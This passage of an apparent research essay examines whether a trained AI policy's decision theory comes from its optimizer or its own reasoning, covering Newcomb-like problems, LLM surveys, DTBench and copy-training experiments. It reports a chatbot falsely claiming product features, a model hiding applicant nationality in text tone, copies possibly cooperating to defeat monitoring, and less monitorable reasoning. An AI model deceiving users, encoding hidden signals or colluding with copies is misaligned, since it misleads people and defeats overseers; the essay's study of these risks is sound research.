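The agent still reasons causally, but about its reward. One-boxing causes the overseer to give a higher score, even though it doesn't cause the money to be in the box.

### Newcomb's problem with and without a visible payoff

Oesterheld illustrates the two extremes with a version of Newcomb's problem that has the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer eventually sees how much the agent made. If the agent made $1,000, the reward is 1,000 under either formula. An evidential agent expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 from one-boxing and 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. A causal agent expects $1,000 more from two-boxing, so it takes both.

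In the other version, the money goes into something that the overseer values but cannot see, so she knows only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a reward of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty gives 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. Either way, the reward for each choice is fixed, so the agent picks the choice with the higher reward, whichever decision theory it follows. Oesterheld gives a more realistic example, in which the agent's decisions correlate with those of agents in distant parts of the world, where the overseer will never see the results.

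Real overseers will often draw on both the action and the outcome. Suppose the overseer checks the payoff with probability s and otherwise goes by the action alone. For a causal agent with an evidential overseer, one-boxing is better by

(1 − s) × $799,000 − s × $1,000,

so the agent takes one box unless the overseer checks more than 99.875% of the time. For an evidential agent with a causal overseer, the two weights change places, and the agent takes one box if she checks more than 0.125% of the time. With these amounts, it is nearly always enough that one of the two is evidential, because $799,000 is at stake under EDT and only $1,000 under CDT. With 5 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one, the thresholds are 37.5% and 62.5%. Oesterheld's advice for such mixed cases is to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

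Ways of assigning credit also stop disagreeing when the reward depends only on the action. The policy then has no separate effect on the reward for Q-learning and policy gradients to miss, so they favour the higher-scoring action, as whole-policy selection does. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging, which Oesterheld's analysis doesn't cover. An overseer who scores paying Omega at its ex ante value of $4,950 will train any of these learners to pay. One who first takes into account that the coin landed tails will score paying at −$100 and train them to refuse.

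### Limits of the model

Oesterheld's agent already has a model of the world and aims to maximize its reward. The paper doesn't cover how an agent might learn such a model, or policies that merely repeat what earned high rewards in training. The agent makes a single decision, which can be a choice of policy, but Oesterheld leaves open whether the results extend to sequences of decisions. The paper's analysis excludes correlations without a causal explanation, such as the match between two copies of a program, because standard causal graphs cannot represent them. Oesterheld expects the results to hold for these correlations too.

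The proofs cover only CDT, EDT and close variants, and they require the reward to be an expected utility. An example from Arbital shows how a different kind of reward can lead to a bad choice. Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he crosses. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect utilities, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying put and −1,000 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and Arthur stays put. An overseer who knows more than the agent is therefore harmless in Oesterheld's model only because her rewards are on a utility scale.

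No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use or extend the model, although researchers have returned to approval-directed agents for other reasons. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) argues that such an agent might not try to manipulate its overseer, because her current self would reject a plan to brainwash her, even if she would approve of it afterward. The post adds that no human could inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so a learned substitute would have to judge them. If so, any decision theory implicit in the substitute's judgments would matter too.

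### Graders and measured outcomes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people usually rate a language model's answers before anyone has acted on them. In Oesterheld's terms, these raters judge the action alone, so their decision theory should determine which answers training favours. When a system's reward comes from measured results, such as clicks or trading profits, the agent's theory matters instead. For a trained system, the agent's theory could mean the way training credits actions, or the policy's own reasoning if the policy aims at reward. In most tasks it makes no difference whose theory applies, because the overseer can learn nothing about the outcome from the action beyond what the action causes.

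The term "outcome-based" can be misleading here. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses it for rewards that depend on how a model's final answer compares with a stored correct one, so the grader doesn't measure anything in the world. If the question is Newcomb's problem and the stored answer is "one box", a model that maximizes reward will write "one box", whatever its own decision theory is.

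Researchers disagree about whether graders should see results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell and eventually became negative. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot, the actual value of the purchases rose.

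Simulating outcomes doesn't necessarily let the agent's theory control its choices, however. Whoever simulates Newcomb's problem has to decide how to fill the imaginary box. If the simulator fills it with probability 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing, the average rewards match those of an evidential overseer. If the probability is the same after either action, they match those of a causal overseer. Unless the simulator has access to the contents of the real box, the reward still depends only on the action, and the simulator's assumptions replace the overseer's theory.

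In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping results away from the overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. This estimate must not depend on the action's observed consequences. For designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer, Oesterheld similarly recommends that the overseer assign rewards before making new observations. Farquhar and colleagues instead aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where a policy earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

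In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through subtle changes in the text, such as a more negative tone. It did not do this under MONA, but it did when the researchers replaced MONA's approval score with the result of a frozen model's loan decision.

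The experiment contained no predictor, so it doesn't test Oesterheld's result. But it does show that a lot can depend on whether the overseer's score incorporates an outcome, even when the optimizer looks only one step ahead. Oesterheld notes that withholding outcomes makes rewards less accurate and may slow learning. Farquhar and colleagues add that a system trained this way would struggle to discover a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which human experts at first mistook for a blunder.

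Many systems train a *reward model* to predict human raters' judgments, then use it to score the policy's new answers. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reward models learn a conditional probability rather than the effect of do(response). Although this resembles the evidential formula, it doesn't make the reward model an evidential overseer, because the ratings it predicts already reflect the raters' own decision theory. If the raters prefer answers that recommend taking both boxes, an accurate reward model will score those answers highly.

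The correlations that mislead reward models also differ from the one in Newcomb's problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a dataset in which the type of prompt always matches whether the user wants helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model trained on it may fail to separate the type of prompt from what the user wants. Its scores can then be wrong for a user who wants harmlessness but writes the type of prompt that was paired with helpfulness. As in the example with random seeds, an evidential reasoner would disregard such a correlation once it no longer held.

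## What language models show about the two levels

A large language model is a single policy that changes over several training stages. It reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for each possible next one. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually on people's preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. None of these stages needs to include a predictor or a copy of the model, yet current models readily favor one answer to Newcomb's problem.

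### What each stage credits

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the optimizer lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token that actually comes next in the training text. Each term scores one prediction, and the text continues in the same way whatever the model predicted.

In preference training, a rater or a reward model scores a complete answer. Training can therefore reward an opening sentence for improving the rest of the answer, but usually not for anything the user does after the rating.

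In reinforcement learning on tasks, one attempt may contain thousands of tokens and many tool calls before a grader scores it. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely. All the attempts in a group come from the same weights, so this method doesn't select between whole policies, even though each score covers a whole attempt.

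| Stage | What one score covers | What earns no credit |
|---|---|---|
| prediction of text | one token of a fixed text | effects of the output on later text |
| preference training | one complete answer | what happens after the rating |
| reinforcement learning on tasks | one attempt, with the results of its tool use | effects of the policy on other attempts |

### Computation that serves later tokens

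Pretraining scores one token at a time, but it also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains. At each position in the text, the network computes internal values that it can use at later positions through the attention mechanism. The gradient of a later token's loss flows back through attention to these values, so training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce that loss. A network with limited capacity may even lose some accuracy on the next token to gain more on later ones.

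The post cites interpretability research in which models retrieved facts about a subject as soon as its name appeared. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The post also describes an informal experiment that compared four ordinary networks with four in which the researchers blocked these gradients. Blocking them made little difference at 117 million parameters but did more harm in larger networks, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment has no published figures, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the existence of the gradient path follows from the architecture alone.

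However, training doesn't reward the model for bringing about convenient outcomes. Suppose half the training texts continue a phrase with word A, after which the next word is always the same, and half continue it with word B, after which eight words are equally likely. Giving A a probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 1 bit on that word, and giving it 0.9 raises the loss to 1.74 bits. The loss on the following word averages 1.5 bits in both cases, because the training text contains B just as often as before. The optimizer therefore doesn't raise A's probability just because A is easier to continue.

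The post calls such training *consequence-blind*. The gradient accounts for how earlier computation affects later predictions, but not for how the model's outputs affect the text, because they have no effect on it. The assumption that they have no effect partly fails once training texts contain models' own output, and the post leaves open what follows from that.

A consequence-blind optimizer can still produce a policy that plans. For example, to predict a strong chess player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. The post adds that a model trained to predict people who seek power will write power-seeking actions on behalf of the person it is simulating. The form of the loss doesn't settle whether the trained model also has goals of its own.

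### Decision theories learned from text

A model can learn decision theories in the same way. Suppose a training text calculates the expected value of paying in counterfactual mugging. The model will predict the figure $4,950 more reliably if it can average the payoffs for heads and tails. Another text may defend two-boxing, and the model will predict it better if it can apply the dominance argument. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both texts accurately, whichever author is right.

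A trained language model can carry out updateless reasoning even though no optimizer ever rewarded it for paying Omega. This is the reverse of the case where selection over whole policies produces a causal reasoner. If the model writes out the calculation and then acts on the result, that gives some support for attributing updateless reasoning to it, even on the computational reading.

The theory a model adopts as its own view depends on what it read and on the later stages of training. Human opinion differs sharply between communities. *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey of models from early 2026, cites a 2020 poll in which about 39% of professional philosophers chose to take both boxes, the most common answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum, in which one-boxers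 outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one. All seven leading models in the informal survey chose one box.

The survey suggests several explanations, including that online writing about decision theory favors one-boxing and that human raters prefer answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative. If raters did encourage one-boxing, they rewarded statements about it, with no predictor involved, so neither explanation requires training in a policy-dependent environment.

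Models often name neither CDT nor EDT when asked directly which theory is correct. According to the post on Kimi, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Before its special training, Kimi K2.6 also tended to name functional or updateless theories when it didn't name CDT.

### Testing knowledge and attitude separately

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It is now called DTBench and has become the standard test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it now has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test *capability*, such as whether a model can work out what CDT recommends in a given case. These questions have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked independently.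 Random guessing scores 40%, and the dataset's creators believe a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible.

The other 130 questions test *attitude*, for example by asking what the agent should do when the theories disagree. These questions have no correct answers. A model's response counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

In the 2024 study, models with higher capability scores leaned more towards EDT. In the informal survey, one-boxing correlated with general ability, as measured by a broad knowledge test and by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same relation between capability and attitude among recent Claude models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding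 from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists no decision theory evaluation in its table of contents.

A comparison between models can't show that understanding decision theory causes the preference for EDT, because more capable models usually also differ in the text they were trained on and in their later training. Anthropic's other result avoids this problem because the weights stayed the same. When the same model reasoned for longer, both its capability score and its agreement with EDT tended to rise. The additional reasoning must account for the change, though it may have led the model to recall more of the literature as well as to understand the problem better.

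The label "EDT" may also be wrong. At the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory (FDT) in most of its attitude transcripts. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT gave the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and not EDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. Only these 12 transcripts can help distinguish a model that follows EDT from one that follows FDT, and they favour FDT. No expert had labelled what FDT recommends, so the count relies on the model's own judgement.

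One of the problems was XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either a scandal is going to cost the agent $150 million or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on the scandal.

Refusing is also the best policy ex ante. If the probability of a scandal is 1%, a policy of refusing costs $1.5 million on average. A policy of paying costs $100.5 million on average, because the agent still suffers the scandals and also receives and pays the demand whenever there is no scandal. Mythos 5 compared the policies in this way and refused. Its choice therefore fits an updateless theory or CDT, but its one-boxing elsewhere rules out plain CDT.

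The informal survey supports the same conclusion. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of EDT recommends not smoking, since smoking is evidence of the lesion. CDT and functional decision theory recommend smoking for anyone who enjoys it. All the models that answered chose to smoke. Some philosophers argue that a more sophisticated evidential reasoner would smoke too, so this problem is a less informative test than XOR blackmail.

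### Choosing when told that the other player is similar

Asking a model to name a decision theory is a different test from asking it to choose in a described dilemma. Kundu and colleagues did the latter, giving nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. Each model made ten choices at each score.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, as CDT recommends. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell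 back to zero at higher scores. No standard decision theory recommends this pattern of cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an identical one.

A separate model checked the models' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications, which gives some indication of why they cooperated. Maximizing one's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. *Superrationality*, the argument that similar reasoners will reach the same choice, appeared in up to 96% of the traces as the score rose. In these traces, models treat cooperation as the self-interested choice given a correlation, as an evidential reasoner would.

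However, what such a reasoner should do at a given similarity score depends on what it assumes about the other player. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, and the reasoner treats a score b as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If it assumes that the other player otherwise defects, cooperating earns b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1 and defecting earns 0, so it cooperates when b is above 50%. If it assumes that the other player otherwise does the opposite, defecting earns 2 × (1 − b), so it cooperates only when b is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common. Two models with the same decision theory could therefore choose differently at a score of 60%.

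Kundu and colleagues formalize a related idea, the *similarity equilibrium*, in which no player gains by switching strategy if each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays put. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, since players then consider only their own deviations, while at b = 1 players must choose the best strategy for everyone to share. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once b reaches 0.5. The models responded to changes in payoffs much as this theory predicts, and matched it more closely when they reasoned for longer.

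Other results fit less well. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated the similarity as high. An evidential reasoner that overestimates similarity will cooperate with players whose choices aren't correlated with its own.

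More reasoning doesn't always bring more cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had models play public goods games, in which each contribution benefits the whole group equally, and found that reasoning models were less cooperative. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about longer reasoning and EDT, because if players see no correlation between their choices, an evidential reasoner has the same incentive as a causal one to leave contributing to others.

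### Training against actual copies

The Kimi experiment compared all three kinds of evidence in one model: choices made against actual copies, answers to described problems, and the theory the model names. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In one, two instances of the same model run market stalls, and each decides whether to hold or slash its prices. The researchers chose the 32 versions because Kimi's initial rate of cooperation differed between them.

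For each prompt, the training program sampled 16 answers and gave each one the average score it would earn against the other 15. If k of the 16 answers cooperate, the scores are:

- a cooperator: 2(k − 1)/15 − 1
- a defector: 2k/15
- the group's average: k/16

With k = 8, cooperators score about −0.07 and defectors about 1.07, while the average is 0.5. The optimizer reinforces each answer according to how far its score is above or below the average, so it makes defection more likely. Yet the average rises with every additional cooperator, from 0 when all defect to 1 when all cooperate. The update again leaves out the policy's effect on its copies. If all 16 answers agree, their scores all equal the average and the optimizer reinforces none of them.

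Training ran for 70 steps, until it converged. Afterwards, in a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 answers is about 32% of the number of questions on which Kimi had agreed only with EDT before training.

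In this case the training method changed the policy's explicit reasoning as well as its choices. This probably happened because Kimi wrote out its reasoning before each choice, and the optimizer reinforced the whole text of answers that ended in defection, including any causal arguments. Reasoning learned from human text can therefore persist through ordinary training but change when training includes real copies.

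According to the post, developers are very unlikely to train production models on direct equivalents of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training in more general multi-agent settings could have a similar effect, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier. Developers might also be able to override that pressure by training for the decision theory they want. According to Anthropic, one reason a model's decision theory matters is that models disposed towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

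### Memorized debates and leading prompts

Models have read the debates that these tests take their problems from, so their answers may be recollections, or guesses about what the questioner wants. The transcripts give this some support. In the XOR blackmail case, Mythos 5 identified the problem's source paper, recalled the paper's verdict and noted the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. In an early training sample, Kimi reasoned that puzzles that stress an identical copy are often designed to elicit cooperation, and then cooperated.

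The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the decision problem itself. After training, Kimi answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none. But it never answered "yes" when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, although most people on that forum favour cooperating.

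Some attitude questions also measure something other than decision theory. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*, a user asks an assistant to check a machine learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but it could simply reflect a view that the warning is unnecessary.

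Changing the payoffs is a better check. The informal survey replaced the $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem with $1,001, as the writer Brian Tomasik had suggested. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing now earns about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. One-boxing is better only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 99.95%. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated much the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box. The survey's author considers Grok's choice more principled, but with those averages neither CDT, EDT nor an updateless theory supports it. It seems more likely that Grok was repeating a familiar answer. The survey ran each model only a few times and asked the follow-up questions in the same conversations as the original ones, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

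Memorization can't explain all the results, however. Most of DTBench's questions are original. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, six models changed their choice as the similarity score rose, whereas a memorized verdict on the prisoner's dilemma would have stayed the same. In the Kimi experiment, training on 32 short stories changed the model's answers to abstract questions that the stories didn't include. This suggests that the model's choices and its stated views share some basis in its weights, although that basis could be as shallow as an association between defecting and the vocabulary of CDT.

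A stronger test would use a real predictor and leave out the familiar story about boxes or copies. The program could run the model once on an ordinary-looking task, use its answer to set the resources available in a second run, and then offer the same choice again. The model would have to work out from the rules that its earlier run had set those resources. It would have no well-known answer to repeat, and its choice would actually affect how well it could do the task.

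## Which level predicts behaviour after deployment

Developers usually fix a policy's weights before they deploy it, so the policy keeps choosing actions but no return reaches an optimizer. The optimizer's criterion may still be the best guide to those actions, because training selected the policy for scoring well on it. Or perhaps only the policy's own computation matters, since it alone now produces the behaviour. A more modest view is that selection makes some policies more likely than others without determining how they reason.

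### Predicting from what scored well

Predicting from the optimizer's criterion doesn't require looking inside the policy. If an optimizer averaged returns over many heads and tails episodes of counterfactual mugging, the policy it kept will probably pay Omega, whether that policy is a lookup table or a reasoner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues accept this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for conditions like those in training, where a policy selected for its score will tend to score well.

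The training criterion predicts a policy's behaviour only through the training history, including the mix of episodes. The policy may therefore keep doing what scored well in training even when it would not score well now. For example, a fixed policy that learned to pay Omega keeps paying even where heads never comes up.

The training history may also fit more than one policy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. The two would go to different places in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, but the training record doesn't show which one the optimizer produced.

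In an ordinary environment with perfect recall, the optimizer and the policy do not disagree, and different decision theories earn the same return. Returns therefore cannot be used to infer how the policy reasons. Most training tasks appear to be of this kind, which is a serious problem for predicting behaviour after deployment from the training criterion alone.

### Predicting from the policy's own computation

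Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap was optimized by its designer to keep water in a bottle, but it does no searching of its own. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. If training produces a network like that, there are two optimizers, which they call the *base optimizer* (here, the training optimizer) and the *mesa-optimizer* (the network; "mesa" is Greek for "below").

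Once training ends, the network's output depends on the network's own objective rather than the base optimizer's, and the two may have matched only during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success but produced humans who pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper presents this as an evocative analogy that probably wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

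"Risks from Learned Optimization" is about objectives rather than decision theories, but its definition of search allows networks to differ in either. The options that a network searches through may be single outputs or whole policies. In counterfactual mugging, a network that searches over outputs after taking Omega's request into account will refuse to pay, while one with the same objective that searches over policies and counts the heads branch will pay. Two networks that both search over outputs can also differ, if one predicts results from correlations and the other from interventions. So even a complete description of a network's objective would not determine its choice in Newcomb's problem.

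Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how updates work. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The update strengthens the computation that led to the reward, which was about trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it, because no update strengthened a computation aimed at the button.

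Turner argues that an optimizer that selects for high return need not produce policies that want high return. If selecting for an outcome produced a desire for it, evolution would have produced organisms that want to spread their genes, which it mostly didn't. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the door or reaching something red.

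Convergence theorems don't settle how a policy will behave after deployment, because they assume that the learner tries everything. A learner that did so would travel across the world for a drug if the drug were rewarding enough, but a real agent never explores that far. Bell and colleagues' theorem that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies has a similar limit. It covers only states that the learner visits infinitely often, so it doesn't determine what a policy will do if it meets its first predictor after training.

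Critics have replied to Turner that evolution is a poor comparison, because human brains contain much besides learning from reward. Another reply is that other targets rarely match reward exactly. If people rate an agent's work, an agent that takes into account what the raters will like can nearly always get slightly more reward than one that considers only the task, and training can reinforce that difference. A third reply is that a simple policy gradient method can train a policy that is itself a learner. The bandit networks described earlier take their own rewards as input and use them to choose the next arm, so in that setting the policy does pursue reward.

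Turner limits the essay to policy gradient methods without a model of the environment, and doesn't analyse the case where developers pretrain a language model first, which is now the usual practice. The replies convincingly show that training can produce policies that aim at reward, but this doesn't make the optimizer's criterion a good predictor of behaviour after deployment. A policy that aims at reward must still act in situations where nobody computes a reward, and it can pursue reward by causal or evidential reasoning.

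The policy's fixed weights determine how it responds to each input, up to random sampling, but in practice an evaluator can use this only by finding out what the weights compute. The easiest source of evidence is the policy's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a finding by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model reasons about its copies without writing that reasoning out, evaluators have no argument about dominance or correlation to examine.

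### Selection as a limit on what is likely

On the compromise view, a high return is evidence about the policy, much as in Bayesian updating. Training strengthens a computation to the extent that the behaviour it causes earns reward. If several computations earn the same reward, their relative chances depend on how likely each was beforehand.

In a hypothetical population, causal reasoners initially outnumber evidential ones by 10 to 1, and each generation copies policies in proportion to their average return. If no episode contains a predictor or a copy, both kinds earn the same, and apart from chance the ratio stays at 10 to 1 however long training lasts. If a few episodes contain a predictor, so that evidential reasoners earn 1% more overall, their number relative to causal reasoners grows over 500 generations by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. This small difference in return is enough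 to reverse the initial ratio, and evidential reasoners end up ahead by more than 14 to 1.

Several policies could all earn the highest possible return in training and then behave differently in deployment. One may aim at reward itself. Another may have a goal that it can achieve only once deployed, and score well so that developers release it. A third may be a set of habits, each suited to one kind of task.

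When several decision theories lead to the same acts in training, pretraining is the obvious candidate for breaking the tie in language models. It would explain why they lean towards evidential and functional answers on decision-theory tests, although few of their training tasks can have rewarded such answers. The amount of computation each theory requires may matter too. Comparing whole policies takes more steps than comparing two acts, so a penalty on long reasoning could favour causal or evidential reasoning over updateless reasoning even where all three lead to the same act.

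Developers also select between models when they test them before release. Choosing between even a few trained versions can break an exact tie, provided that the tests include a predictor, much as it can when an engineer keeps the best of several runs.

This view also has weaknesses. During training, the policy may never try the behaviour that would have earned the most reward, so the policy with the highest return may not be among the candidates. An early accident can also determine what the policy explores later. If it tries a trick clumsily, fails and stops trying, it never reaches a subtler version that would have worked. The view is also hard to refute as long as anyone can attribute an unexpected result to the starting point. Making it testable requires measuring that starting point separately, for example by giving the model the same decision problems before reinforcement learning begins.

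This view seems the most defensible of the three, mainly because it gives the two levels different roles. The optimizer's criterion narrows the set of candidate policies, and each remaining policy's computation determines what it does in cases training never covered.

### Credit rules and reasoning combined

The table below combines the two credit rules with four kinds of policy. In every row, the policy was trained only on ordinary tasks, with no predictors or copies. The new problems are Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, each with a predictor that reads the policy. In the last column, the optimizer resumes training the policy on repeated rounds of those two problems.

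| Credit in training | Reasoning | Example | Tasks like training | New problems | If training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole policies | habit | evolved lookup table for mazes | best act | arbitrary | one box, pays |
| whole policies | causal | evolved planner that simulates the effects of each move | best act | both boxes, refuses | one box, pays |
| whole policies | evidential | evolved forecaster that picks the act with the best predicted return | best act | one box, refuses | one box, pays |
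| whole policies | updateless | evolved planner that compares complete plans, including branches that didn't occur | best act | one box, pays | one box, pays |
| single actions | habit | Q-table for mazes | best act | arbitrary | both boxes, refuses |
| single actions | causal | game-playing network that has learned to look ahead | best act | both boxes, refuses | both boxes, refuses |
| single actions | evidential | language model that learned evidential arguments from text, then trained on programming | best act | one box, refuses | both boxes, refuses |
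| single actions | updateless | language model that compares policies before it answers, then trained on programming | best act | one box, pays | both boxes, refuses |

On tasks like those in training, the prediction depends on neither the optimizer's credit rule nor the policy's reasoning. When the policy first meets a new problem, the prediction depends only on its reasoning, and after enough further training, the prediction depends only on the credit rule. People who disagree about which level predicts behaviour may be thinking of different situations.

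The entries depend on assumptions from earlier sections. The causal reasoner is sure it isn't the predictor's simulation. The evidential reasoner doesn't already know its own action probabilities, so it can learn something from its act about what the predictor read. Further training by whole-policy selection needs candidate policies that give different answers, and enough episodes for each. Further training by action-level credit needs some exploration, and its log contains only the real actions.

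How long the policy's reasoning continues to predict behaviour after training resumes can vary widely. In the version of Newcomb's problem with 5 and 10 in the boxes, the average policy gradient step is −5p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. With a learning rate of 0.01, a policy that follows this average step takes about 270 updates to fall from 90% one-boxing to 50%. It takes about 2,200 updates from 99% and about 20,000 from 99.9%.

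### An agent that meets its copies

Suppose a company trains a programming agent with action-level credit, only on tasks it does alone, and then deploys thousands of copies on shared servers. Each copy tries to do well on its own task. Two copies meet, and each must decide whether to release some spare server time, a kind of choice the agent has never encountered. Releasing it takes 1 point from the copy's own task and adds 2 points to the other's.

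The meeting doesn't affect the agent's ordinary programming work, where it will write the kind of code that scored well. To predict what the agent will do in the first meeting, the evaluator has to know how it reasons. A causal reasoner keeps the time, because releasing it lowers its score by 1 point whatever the other copy does. An evidential reasoner that expects the copy to match its choice releases the time, because each gets 1 point if both release and 0 if both keep.

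A policy that acts from habit will do whatever its training made most natural. An agent that always worked alone in training had no reason to leave server time unused, so it probably learned to take all the time available. It would then keep the time, as a causal reasoner would, but without considering the other copy. An evaluator who saw only the choice might wrongly conclude that the agent reasons causally.

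In another version of the case, evidential and updateless reasoning lead to different choices. The company assigns an urgent task to one of the two copies at random and a routine task to the other. The copy with the routine task can give up time that is worth 1 point to its own task and 3 points to the urgent one. An evidential reasoner keeps the time, because the copy with the urgent task has no matching choice for its own choice to be evidence about. An updateless reasoner who treats both copies as following one policy judges that policy by its expected value before the company assigned the tasks. Giving is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point per copy on average, so it gives up the time even after learning that it has the routine task.

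If training continues in deployment, how the agent changes depends on what the company scores. If the company scores each copy's actions by the result of that copy's own task, training reinforces keeping the time, just as training Kimi against its own copies reinforced defection. If the company compares whole versions of the agent by their average results across all servers, a version that releases time in the symmetric case earns 1 point per meeting and a version that keeps it earns 0, so the company will replace the version that keeps time with the one that releases it.

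The company could also credit each copy with the total for both tasks. Releasing time then raises the score by 2 − 1 = 1 whatever the other copy does, so even action-level credit favours it. A causal reasoner who cares about the total would release the time at the first meeting. Cooperation between copies is therefore evidence of evidential or updateless reasoning only if each copy cares about its own result alone, which is often doubtful for agents that work for the same company.

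### How trained dispositions carry over

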